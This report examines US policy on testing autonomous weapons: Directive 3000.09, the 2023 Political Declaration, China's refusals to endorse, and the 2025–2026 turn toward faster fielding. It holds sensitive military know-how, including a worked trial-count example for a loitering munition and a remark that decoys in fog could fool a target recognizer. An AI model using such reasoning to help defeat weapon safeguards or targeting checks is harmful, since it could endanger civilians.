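# The US government position on sharing military AI testing norms with rivals

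## The Pentagon's testing rule for autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2023

The United States publishes the rules by which its armed forces must test weapons that choose their own targets. The main text is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Anyone can download it, including officers of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). In 2023 the US government also drafted a non-binding Political Declaration calling on other states to test their military AI rigorously. It is less clear whether the government wants its rivals to adopt such rules, and whether it will help them do so. Helping could keep a badly tested Chinese or Russian weapon from firing on the wrong ship and starting a crisis nobody wanted, but it could also make rivals' weapons more effective.

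The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The process of checking such a system is called TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks that engineers built the system to its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. Test and evaluation uses trials, first under controlled conditions and later in the field, to show how well the system works under realistic conditions.

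The United States could share testing norms, test methods or test data, and these would reveal very different amounts to a rival. A testing norm is a published statement of what to test and to what general standard. "Test the weapon against an enemy who is trying to fool it" is a norm, and a rival who reads it learns next to nothing about any American weapon. A test method is the procedure, including its metrics, scenarios and tools. If the Pentagon shared the decoys, jamming signals and weather conditions it uses to test a drone's target recognizer, a rival would learn which tricks the Americans expect and, from the gaps, which ones they have not thought of. It could also use the same set to improve its own drones. Test data are the results for a particular system, including its failures. If the data showed that the recognizer mistook a plywood launcher for a real one in 30% of foggy trials,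 a rival would learn that it could use plywood decoys in fog to fool the drone.

Directive 3000.09 is almost entirely a norm. It contains very little method and no data.

### Why the Pentagon wrote the directive, and what it changed in 2023

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* on November 21, 2012. Its stated purpose was to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", roughly, attacks on people or things that no commander meant to attack. No other country had yet published such a detailed policy, according to Human Rights Watch, the advocacy group that co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign.

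Pentagon directives lapse unless the department renews them, and Directive 3000.09 had a ten-year term. By the end of that term, it had caused confusion both inside and outside the Pentagon. In *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, the defense analyst Lauren Kahn (2023) reports that some Pentagon leaders saw the directive's extra review as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) that one aim was clearer language. The Pentagon also had foreign readers in mind. Its January 2023 press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, presented the update as part of a commitment to being a "transparent global leader" in this area.

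The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25, 2023, keeps the structure of the 2012 version. It adds tests specific to AI, a limit on the area of an engagement, a working group that advises weapon programs on whether they need review, and a link to the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. It also requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons work as intended, whereas the 2012 version required testing to "ensure" that they do. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, calls this a softer requirement in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), a line-by-line commentary. President Trump ordered a further update in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

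### What the testers have to show

The core testing rules take up one page, Section 3 of the 2023 text. They cover autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. They apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon, including on a fast acquisition track. The organization that owns the weapon (the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, Special Operations Command or a defense agency) carries out the tests. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing, which engineers run while they can still change the design. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing, in which troops use the weapon in conditions close to combat.

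Weapons must function as anticipated in realistic operational environments, so a successful test on an empty range in good weather is weak evidence that a weapon meets this requirement. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards for realism, approves the operational test plans of major programs, and judges whether the weapons under that office's oversight have met the standards. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on testing the AI components.

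Tests in a realistic environment must assume "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The last five words were added in 2023. They plausibly require testers to try countermeasures but excuse them from far-fetched ones, and someone has to decide which countermeasures are far-fetched. Possible enemy actions in the glossary's list of causes of failure include jamming, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals), decoys and cyberattacks. The weapon's owner runs the tests, including repeated cyber tests. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the metrics, paying particular attention to the risk that outsiders interfere with the weapon.

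Testing must also include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior that no designer planned and that appears only when the system operates in a complex environment. Nobody can write a test case for behavior nobody has anticipated, so in practice this presumably means running the weapon through many varied situations, largely in simulation, and looking for surprises. The Pentagon does not prescribe a technique. The weapon's owner does the analysis, while the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the development of new methods.

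After initial operational testing, the formal field trial of a new system, any change must go through appropriate tests to show that it has not degraded critical safety features. In 2012 the Pentagon prescribed regression testing, in which testers rerun earlier tests on the new software. In 2023 it asked for the "best-available" means instead, and Scharre considers that flexibility important because the technology moves fast. A new operating state, such as searching, tracking or attacking, needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may call for a new operational test of the whole system. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs this work.

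A change to a weapon's system through machine learning would also require retesting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The owner must monitor the weapon's surroundings after fielding, because a system can become unreliable even if its code stays the same. For AI systems, testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new input data, a requirement that had no counterpart in 2012.

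The limits on time and area are in the directive's general policies, not in Section 3. A weapon must complete its engagement within a period and geographic area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The 2012 text had only the time limit. The directive sets no specific number of hours or kilometers, but Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. The weapon's owner designs and tests for these limits. If a weapon needs senior review, the reviewing officials check its design against these limits.

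### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision kept this phrase and did not define "appropriate".

The phrase requires a person to assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The phrase does not require a human in the loop, the usual term for an operator who selects the targets that a weapon attacks, because an autonomous weapon is by definition one that can attack without further action by anyone.

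In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report, an unnamed Pentagon official maintained that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive does not require this. A foreign government that relied on the official's account would adopt a stricter norm than the American one.

### Senior review, its exemptions and its waiver

Three senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. In the first review, they examine the design and plans to see whether the weapon leaves room for human judgment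 and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and whether there is an adequate test plan. In the second, they examine the test results and whether engineers have shown that they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior. Lawyers review the weapon both times.

The following weapons are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
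- operator-supervised weapons that defend installations or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again targeting only equipment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new. Scharre points out that the Pentagon could now put a supervised ship-defense system like the Navy's Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. He also notes that the exemption does not require an attack to be sudden or massed.

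The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 waiver clause named all three reviewing officials together as the requesters, and the waiver could not cover the legal review. Since 2023, any one of four officials can request a waiver. The clause also no longer excludes the legal review, although a separate paragraph still requires the weapon's owner to conduct one.

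An exemption or waiver does not change Section 3, so on paper the weapon still needs all its tests. But the weapon does not go before the group of senior officials who could stop it if the tests were poor.

### A worked example

A hypothetical munition is a small drone that circles over an area for up to an hour, looks for mobile missile launchers with a recognizer trained on images, and dives on what it finds. The munition is autonomous because the operator chooses the area and the time but not the individual launcher. No exemption applies because it attacks instead of defending a ship or a base.

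The senior officials first review the design and test plan. If they approve, engineers train the recognizer, run it on recorded footage and in simulation, and look for unexpected behavior. Troops then fly the munition against decoys, under jamming, and near fuel trucks that look like launchers from above. If a failure means a dive on anything other than a launcher, how many trials would it take to show that the munition fails less than 1% of the time?

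If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure would be 0.99 to the power *n*. For 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, that chance has to fall below 5%:

0.99^*n* < 0.05, so *n* > ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.07

The testers therefore need 299 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need 473 in total. If the target failure rate is 0.1% instead of 1%, they need 2,995 trials without a failure. If they can run only 50 live flights and none fails, they can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 5.8%.

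These numbers are only an illustration. The directive sets no numerical standard for passing, such as a failure rate, a number of trials, or a level of confidence. The closest it comes is requiring "sufficient confidence" and, in its glossary, defining minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is responsible for overseeing the "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and Scharre expects those thresholds to help determine how safe a weapon must be.

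The calculation also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Flights over the same range, past the same decoys, are not independent. An enemy also will not choose conditions at random. Once it finds a decoy that works, it will use that decoy every time, and 299 trials without a failure are weak evidence of how the weapon will respond to a decoy the testers never tried.

Suppose troops field the munition, the enemy repaints its launchers, and engineers retrain the recognizer on new images. Retraining can change how a neural network responds even to scenes unrelated to the paint, so the 299 trials apply only to the old version and, strictly, the count restarts at zero. Testers can keep some of the old evidence by running stored footage through both versions and comparing the results, but they cannot use footage to test how the munition and a reacting enemy affect each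 other.

The directive calls for "appropriate" testing of such a change. The munition still searches, tracks and dives, so on a narrow reading the special rules for new operating states do not apply. A new senior review is necessary only if the algorithm differs so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. Somebody in the Pentagon has to decide how many of the 299 flights to repeat, probably in a hurry, because the ability to reprogram quickly was a condition of fielding. A foreign military that adopted Directive 3000.09 word for word would not have the Pentagon's method for making that decision or the data from the flights.

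### The dispute over loopholes

Human Rights Watch judged that the 2023 directive did not adequately address the risks of autonomous weapons. It objected that the Pentagon can waive the senior review and that the policy does not absolutely prohibit any autonomous weapon, even one that targets people. It also objected that nobody has defined an "appropriate" level of judgment or settled who decides on it, and that "sufficient confidence" is weaker than "ensure". The drafters deleted several references to "control", including one to losing control of a weapon to unauthorized parties. At a briefing for civil society groups on January 30, 2023, an unnamed Pentagon official attributed this to technical accuracy and to questions about how control differs from judgment.

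Kahn disputes Human Rights Watch's earlier description of the 2012 directive as a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. She says the directive identifies which weapons need extra scrutiny before development, and neither prohibits nor permits any type of weapon. If she is right, it makes little sense to treat the directive as a failed ban, though one can still want a ban.

Her argument does not rebut the complaint about the waiver. Scharre's view of the waiver is close to that of Human Rights Watch, and he describes it as effectively an "escape clause" from the whole approval process. But he thinks the 2023 text is stricter in other places, notably where it requires another review for substantially modified weapons and a new check on risks to non-targets.

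The US government has defended the vagueness of "appropriate" as deliberate. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon and every setting. That seems correct, but it also means a rival could adopt the norm without changing much.

### Whether any weapon has gone through senior review

There is little public information about how the review has been used. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson stated that no weapon had been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense observed in 2023 that this meant either no program had the features that trigger a review, or any program that did had received a waiver. In November 2022 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the review, and in March 2023 Kahn saw no evidence of a change.

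After the reissue, officials mostly declined to answer questions about weapon reviews. At the briefing on January 30, 2023, the unnamed official would not comment on individual systems. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports the one partial exception. In August 2023 a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told the outlet that the department had started the process, and added that the details were "not unclassified". That might mean that a particular weapon was under review, or only that the new procedures were in use, but it does not show that any review had been completed. In September 2023 a spokesperson refused to discuss any specific weapon, and had nothing to add when DefenseScoop asked again for its October report.

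Little information has become public since. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had already developed lethal autonomous weapons. In July 2026 Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, knew of no reports that the US military had authorized offensive fully autonomous weapons for deployment, and of no direct Pentagon statement that it was not deploying them. Congress now requires an annual report to its defense committees on approvals and deployments.

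## The 2023 Political Declaration and the search for endorsements, 2023 to 2024

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon. On February 16, 2023, three weeks after the Pentagon reissued it, the State Department offered other governments the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text built on similar ideas. Bonnie Jenkins, the Under Secretary of State for Arms Control, presented it in The Hague at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea hosted. "We invite all states to join us in implementing international norms," she said, as quoted in IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*. Taken literally, the invitation included China and Russia, although the hosts had excluded Russia from the summit over its invasion of Ukraine.

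### Two documents from one summit

The summit produced two documents with similar names. One was a joint "call to action" on responsible military AI. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a report published for the American Society of International Law, says that 57 governments supported the call, including the United States, China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. The call invited states to develop national frameworks and principles, but Kahn (2024) points out in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* that it contained no substantial new guidelines.

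The other document was the American Declaration, which had twelve points, including one on rigorous testing. China did not endorse it, and by late October 2023 the State Department had not yet announced any endorsing states.

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons disliked the Declaration from the start. A Stop Killer Robots official called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was milder. The United States opposed a binding treaty, and its critics suspected that a voluntary text would take the place of one. The *State Department response to Breaking Defense* (March 2023) described the Declaration as a foundation for dialogue on "best practices that militaries should follow".

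### What changed before the relaunch

American officials spent much of 2023 consulting other governments and relaunched the Declaration on November 13 with ten measures instead of twelve. The security analyst Michael Depp writes in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) that most of the changes came from haggling over individual words. The largest change removed a commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jenkins said the drafters took it out so that it would not become a "stumbling block" for potential endorsers, Breaking Defense reported.

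The main sentence on testing survived intact. It asks states to put the safety, security and effectiveness of their military AI through "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance", covering each system's defined uses and its whole life from design to retirement. Assurance here means, roughly, the wider body of evidence that a system will behave as intended. The drafters loosened much of the language around that sentence, as one can see by comparing the February points, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces, with the final text in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*:

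- In February, systems that keep learning in use had to undergo monitoring. In November, states had to ensure that critical safety features had not deteriorated, "through processes such as monitoring".
- In February, engineers had to design systems that could notice and avoid unintended consequences, and that people could switch off if they misbehaved. In November, both became examples of "appropriate safeguards".
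- In February, personnel had to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase at the center of Directive 3000.09. In November, they only had to exercise "appropriate care".
- In February, states had to publish their principles for military AI and discuss how to apply the Declaration to their exports. Neither duty is in the November text, though endorsers do promise to release "appropriate information" about what they are doing.

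The change on monitoring is easy to defend because it sets the goal and leaves the technique open. Losing the firm requirement for an off switch seems worse, though the Declaration covers all military AI, including payroll software, and a rule written for drones does not fit all of it.

The drafters also tightened a few points. A system's methods and data now have to be transparent to a state's defense personnel as well as auditable by them, and training has to address automation bias, people's tendency to trust machines too much. The drafters kept the commitment to continued discussion but moved it to the list of promises at the end; Depp mistakenly thinks they abandoned it.

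### The Declaration beside Directive 3000.09

The final text has a counterpart for most of the directive's main testing rules, but in a much more general form.

| Political Declaration | Directive 3000.09 | What the Declaration leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Systems have "explicit, well-defined uses" | Weapons finish an engagement within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions | Any limit on time or area |
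| "Appropriate and rigorous" testing across the life cycle | Developmental and operational tests in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts | The realistic conditions, the enemy, and the offices that oversee the tests |
| Learning systems keep their critical safety features | Testers check those features after any change, and the owner monitors the fielded weapon | An explicit duty to retest after a change |
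| Safeguards, such as detecting unintended behavior and switching the system off | Testers look for emergent behavior, and the weapon stops or asks for input if it cannot stay within its limits | A firm requirement for any particular safeguard |
| Senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Three senior officials approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding | The named posts and both approvals |

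Some of this was unavoidable, because a text for every state could hardly assign work to a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post that Malawi, for example, does not have. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) gives the Pentagon's senior reviews as one example of the oversight the Declaration calls for. Shawn Steene, the Pentagon's senior adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the Declaration, so this is good evidence that the drafters had Directive 3000.09 in mind. But an endorser can set up much weaker oversight and still say that it complies.

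The Declaration has no inspections, no reporting schedule and no body to hear complaints, so nobody checks whether a state that endorses it complies. Steene and his co-author Chris Jenks, a law-of-war adviser to the US Army, add that its auditing measure gives no access to anyone outside a state's own defense establishment.

Suppose an endorsing state builds the launcher-hunting drone from the earlier example and flies it 50 times over the same range without a failure. Its defense ministry can call that testing appropriate and rigorous. Steene and Jenks write that testing should become more rigorous as the consequences of failure grow, which would mean more trials for this drone than for a scheduling program, but they do not suggest how many. The other endorsers also have no right to see the test results.

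### The endorsers

Once the United States had a revised text, support grew quickly for a few weeks and then more slowly:

- **November 1, 2023:** 32 states, according to Steene and Jenks, on the day that Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements. Other accounts give 31, probably because they leave out the United States.
- **November 13, 2023:** 45 states plus the United States, all named in the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023).
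- **November 22, 2023:** 47, in a Pentagon news report by Vergun (2023), *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*.
- **January 9, 2024:** 51 including the United States, according to the Pentagon's Michael Horowitz in DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* (2024).
- **March 20, 2024:** 54, one of which joined during the endorsers' first meeting, according to the University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024).
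- **October 29, 2024:** "almost 60", in a speech by Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks that DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024) covers. No senior official seems to have announced a later figure.

US officials often stressed the variety of the list, which included Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Singapore as well as most of NATO. But Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out ‘responsible AI’* (2024) noted that China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and India were missing. Depp objects that a government that talks only to those who already agree writes down an existing norm without changing what anyone does. He was thinking mainly of undecided states in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia, but the point applies even more to rivals.

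Kahn is more positive, calling the Declaration the most comprehensive multilateral confidence-building measure for military AI. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as notification or information exchange, meant to lower the risk of accidents or misunderstandings between rivals. Her Cold War precedents include the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which worked because the American and Soviet navies had both accepted it. China and Russia have not endorsed the Declaration, but they can still learn from it what the United States considers responsible, and it may make the endorsers' own systems less likely to malfunction. It gives Washington no new information about PLA testing. Kahn herself wants more initiatives alongside it and a way to measure states' progress.

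### What endorsers received

The State Department promised endorsers an exchange of best practices, expert meetings and help building capacity. The main event was a closed meeting at the University of Maryland on March 19 and 20, 2024, which 161 representatives of 60 countries attended in person or online. Forty-six of those countries had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were putting the principles into practice.

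The participants set up three working groups, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which was to work on the three measures most closely related to testing: well-defined uses, rigorous testing, and safeguards against failure. Madeline Mortelmans, then acting assistant secretary of defense for strategy, said the Pentagon felt it had a "particular comparative advantage" in these technical areas. Canada and Portugal led a group on accountability, and Austria led one on oversight. All three groups were to work until a second full meeting, planned for 2025.

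Matthew Kuan Johnson, the chief architect of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, also walked delegates through it and answered questions. The toolkit is a set of online materials for applying the Pentagon's AI principles in a project. Johnson said afterwards that the next step was to get from high-level principles to "processes, benchmarks, test, evaluation, metrics". His explanation was useful to endorsers, but they gained no new access to the toolkit, which had been public since November 2023.

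In May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior State Department arms control official, was asked about technical help for Southeast Asian militaries. He answered that the Declaration was "not an effort aimed at building any specific technical capacity" (U.S. State Department, *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean*, 2024). He did want to help states build the capacity to carry out its rules. The distinction is blurry for testing, because better tests also lead to better weapons.

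### Test methods for allies

The Pentagon shares more with its allies in other forums, though it is hard to tell how much of this concerns testing. The AI Partnership for Defense, which the Pentagon founded in 2020, has 16 member nations. It held its first in-person meeting in October 2024, with tabletop exercises and discussions of the technical side of responsible AI. *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024), from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), credits the "confidential setting" with making the talk more candid. That suggests members hear things the Pentagon does not publish, but the account does not mention any specific test procedure or result.

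Allies could also get test methods through older defense science agreements. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, a study by Georgetown University's research center CSET, argues that the Pentagon could use these agreements to cooperate on testing and evaluation without negotiating new ones. The study proposes this cooperation but does not show that it was taking place.

The Pentagon has meanwhile made some general methods public. In May 2024 the CDAO announced four frameworks for testing AI, one each for the model itself, how people work with it, how it fits into a larger system, and how it performs in the field (CDAO 2024). The first, for example, covers data quality and drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as real-world conditions diverge from the training data. An earlier public briefing, CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), lists international allies among those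 the office wants to have "justified confidence" in American systems.

Chinese engineers can read the public toolkit and that briefing as easily as Canadian engineers can, so the Pentagon was already sharing a little general test method with its rivals, without negotiating or asking for anything in return. No published account of these forums shows the Pentagon sharing test data, or the decoys, scenarios and pass marks for a particular weapon, even with allies.

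### Why China stayed out

US officials repeatedly said that China could join. In January 2024 Horowitz described the norms as ones that "all countries should be able to get behind" (Gill, 2024, *DoD hoping to build international cooperation on responsible AI, autonomy*). Dean was more explicit that May, saying that the group "does not include China" but that the United States was open to "constructive contributions from any country" ready to play a meaningful role. Neither official described a specific approach to Beijing about the Declaration or offered China anything for endorsing it.

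China said more about what it wanted instead than about why it refused. At The Hague it recommended working through the United Nations, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. A commentary the next month in the state-run China Daily welcomed the call to action as a "valuable consensus", but complained that the United States was stepping up strategic competition and sanctions and restricting China's access to the resources it needed for AI. On this view, Washington was asking for cooperation on safety while trying to hold Chinese AI back.

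Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense in November 2023 that China often refuses to endorse "responsible" practices because it regards responsibility as a politically charged idea without an objective meaning. This cannot be the full explanation, since China had accepted a call to action with "responsible" in its title nine months earlier. Zhao also said that China was trying to counterbalance American efforts to set the rules for military AI, which seems a stronger explanation because the Declaration was an American text.

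China's preference for the UN also needs qualification. Zhao said that China favored the expert group in Geneva, which works by consensus, so any state can block a result. In the autumn of 2023, the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while China abstained. Analysts quoted in Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* thought China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its own military options. The United States had also long preferred Geneva, for similar reasons.

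At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, more than 60 countries, including the United States, supported a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". China again stayed out, as one of roughly 30 countries that sent a government representative but did not support the document. Fox News (2024) reported that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, when asked about it, gave no reason and pointed to the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi Jinping had launched the year before. The state-run Global Times (2024) accused foreign media of hyping the story and cited Mao's call for an "open, just and effective mechanism on security governance".

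The AFP report in Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) does not show that China rejected the blueprint because of its line on human control over nuclear weapons, as some headlines suggested. It quotes no Chinese official, and the Chinese embassy in Seoul had not answered by the time it appeared. Fear of strict testing rules is an even less likely reason. According to *International Guidelines for Military AI*, a newsletter summary of the blueprint, it left technical standards and enforcement to each country, so China could have signed without changing its tests. Chinese experts were also willing to discuss testing unofficially. In December 2024, some of them completed a paper on test practices with American, Indian and European colleagues, CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024).

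## Fewer international pledges and faster fielding, 2025 to 2026

In 2024 the United States supported the Seoul blueprint and voted for a UN resolution on military AI. Under the second Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, it voted against the next version of the resolution and did not sign the next summit's declaration. The administration still presents the Pentagon's own rules as a model for the world. It has also ordered the Pentagon to rewrite them and is pushing the armed forces to field autonomous weapons faster.

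### Votes against UN resolutions

On November 6, 2025, the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). China did not vote against it. The resolution urges states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI, and provides for three days of talks in 2026.

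The United States' *Explanation of vote* said that the administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", and that the resolution risked leading toward centralized control of the technology and of American troops. The objection was to where the process might lead, since three days of talks fell far short of centralized control. The statement called the United States the "gold standard" for the use of AI, noting that its military had been the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons. It also welcomed engagement with other countries on military AI outside the UN.

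The United States also opposed a resolution on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, which passed by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. The resolution called on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in ultimate control of the use of those weapons.

The committee approved a third resolution, on autonomous weapons, by 156 votes to 5, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly adopted it on December 1 by 164 to 6. Only three states had voted against the previous year's resolution. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, but these totals do not show how it voted in 2025.

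The 2025 text called on the expert group in Geneva to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, "with a view to future negotiation". In September 2025, 42 states had told the group they were ready to start negotiating. The group met again from August 31 to September 4, 2026, and its mandate ends that year. The administration is hostile to UN control, but that does not establish what it wants from the Geneva talks, because the United States can block any rule it dislikes there.

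### The summit in A Coruña

The third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4 and 5, 2026, was the kind of engagement outside the UN that the diplomats had said they welcomed. Dawn, drawing on Reuters, reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the summit's declaration, and that the United States and China did not. About 60 countries had backed the Seoul blueprint.

The declaration was again non-binding. Its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing, and operator training. It also encouraged signatories to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", an exception broad enough to let each state withhold its test methods and data. On testing, it seems to go little further than the Political Declaration, in which the United States itself had called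 for "appropriate and rigorous" tests, so the testing principle is unlikely to be why Washington did not sign.

Dawn's report includes no explanation from any US official, and the objection to UN control does not apply to a summit the UN did not run. Several attendees and delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. His description could apply to both Washington and Beijing.

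Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* presents in English the views of Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, on why both governments declined. Jin thinks Washington fears that international rules would slow its deployment of military AI and does not want to write standards with China. The first reason is plausible, but the second fits poorly with the 2023 Hague summit, where both governments backed the same call to action. Jin attributes China's refusal to vague terms such as "responsible use" and to its wish to avoid limits on its military AI while it catches up.

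In its account of the summit, the Chinese Foreign Ministry did not say why China had not signed. It said the head of the delegation, Li Chijiang, called for weapons to remain under human control and for a larger UN role. The ministry also promised "policy transparency" but did not describe how China tests its weapons.

### The status of the Political Declaration

It is unclear whether the administration still regards the Political Declaration as its policy. When American diplomats defended the country's record at the UN in November 2025, they cited the Pentagon's autonomy policy and its ethical principles for AI, but not the Declaration, the obvious example of American engagement outside the UN.

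President Trump's June 5, 2026, memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, also does not instruct the State Department to promote testing norms or recruit endorsers. The department's one specific task is to develop a strategy for engaging allies and partners and for sharing with them what US intelligence agencies learn about threatening foreign AI.

These omissions suggest that the Declaration is a low priority, but they do not amount to a withdrawal. A government can stop promoting a non-binding text without announcing that it has left. It is also unclear whether the endorsers held the second full meeting they had planned for 2025.

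### The rewrite of Directive 3000.09

In NSPM-11, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the text every year afterwards. The update was still pending when Just Security published Tan's article in late July. No new version seems to have become public since, so the January 2023 text is probably still in force.

The White House memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", without identifying any. But it also requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and rigorous measures that include testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It defines robustness to include performance "outside intended operating conditions". Read literally, this is demanding, because engineers who had built the launcher-hunting drone for the desert would also have to find out how it performs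 in snow.

NSPM-11 also calls for a plan for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. It gave the Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to submit standardized methods for testing AI in national security. White House officials are to review the methods before publication "where appropriate", and some may be classified. The government could therefore publish more of its general test methods, which China could read. NSPM-11 does not provide for sharing unpublished methods with other governments.

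The rewrite could also change what the directive covers. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The 2023 text is about weapons, so a program that only recommends targets to an officer can fall outside it. Troops can already use commercial models such as Claude to identify likely targets, according to NOTUS. It reports that this use came under scrutiny during the 2026 war with Iran, after US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labeled it as a military facility. If the Pentagon accepted CSIS's definition, Section 3 would apply to targeting software as well as to missiles.

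### Orders to field weapons faster

The push for speed began before NSPM-11. In its July 2025 memo *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, the Pentagon promised to invest in one-way attack drones and loitering munitions, the class that includes the launcher-hunting drone. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum calling for an "AI-first" fighting force.

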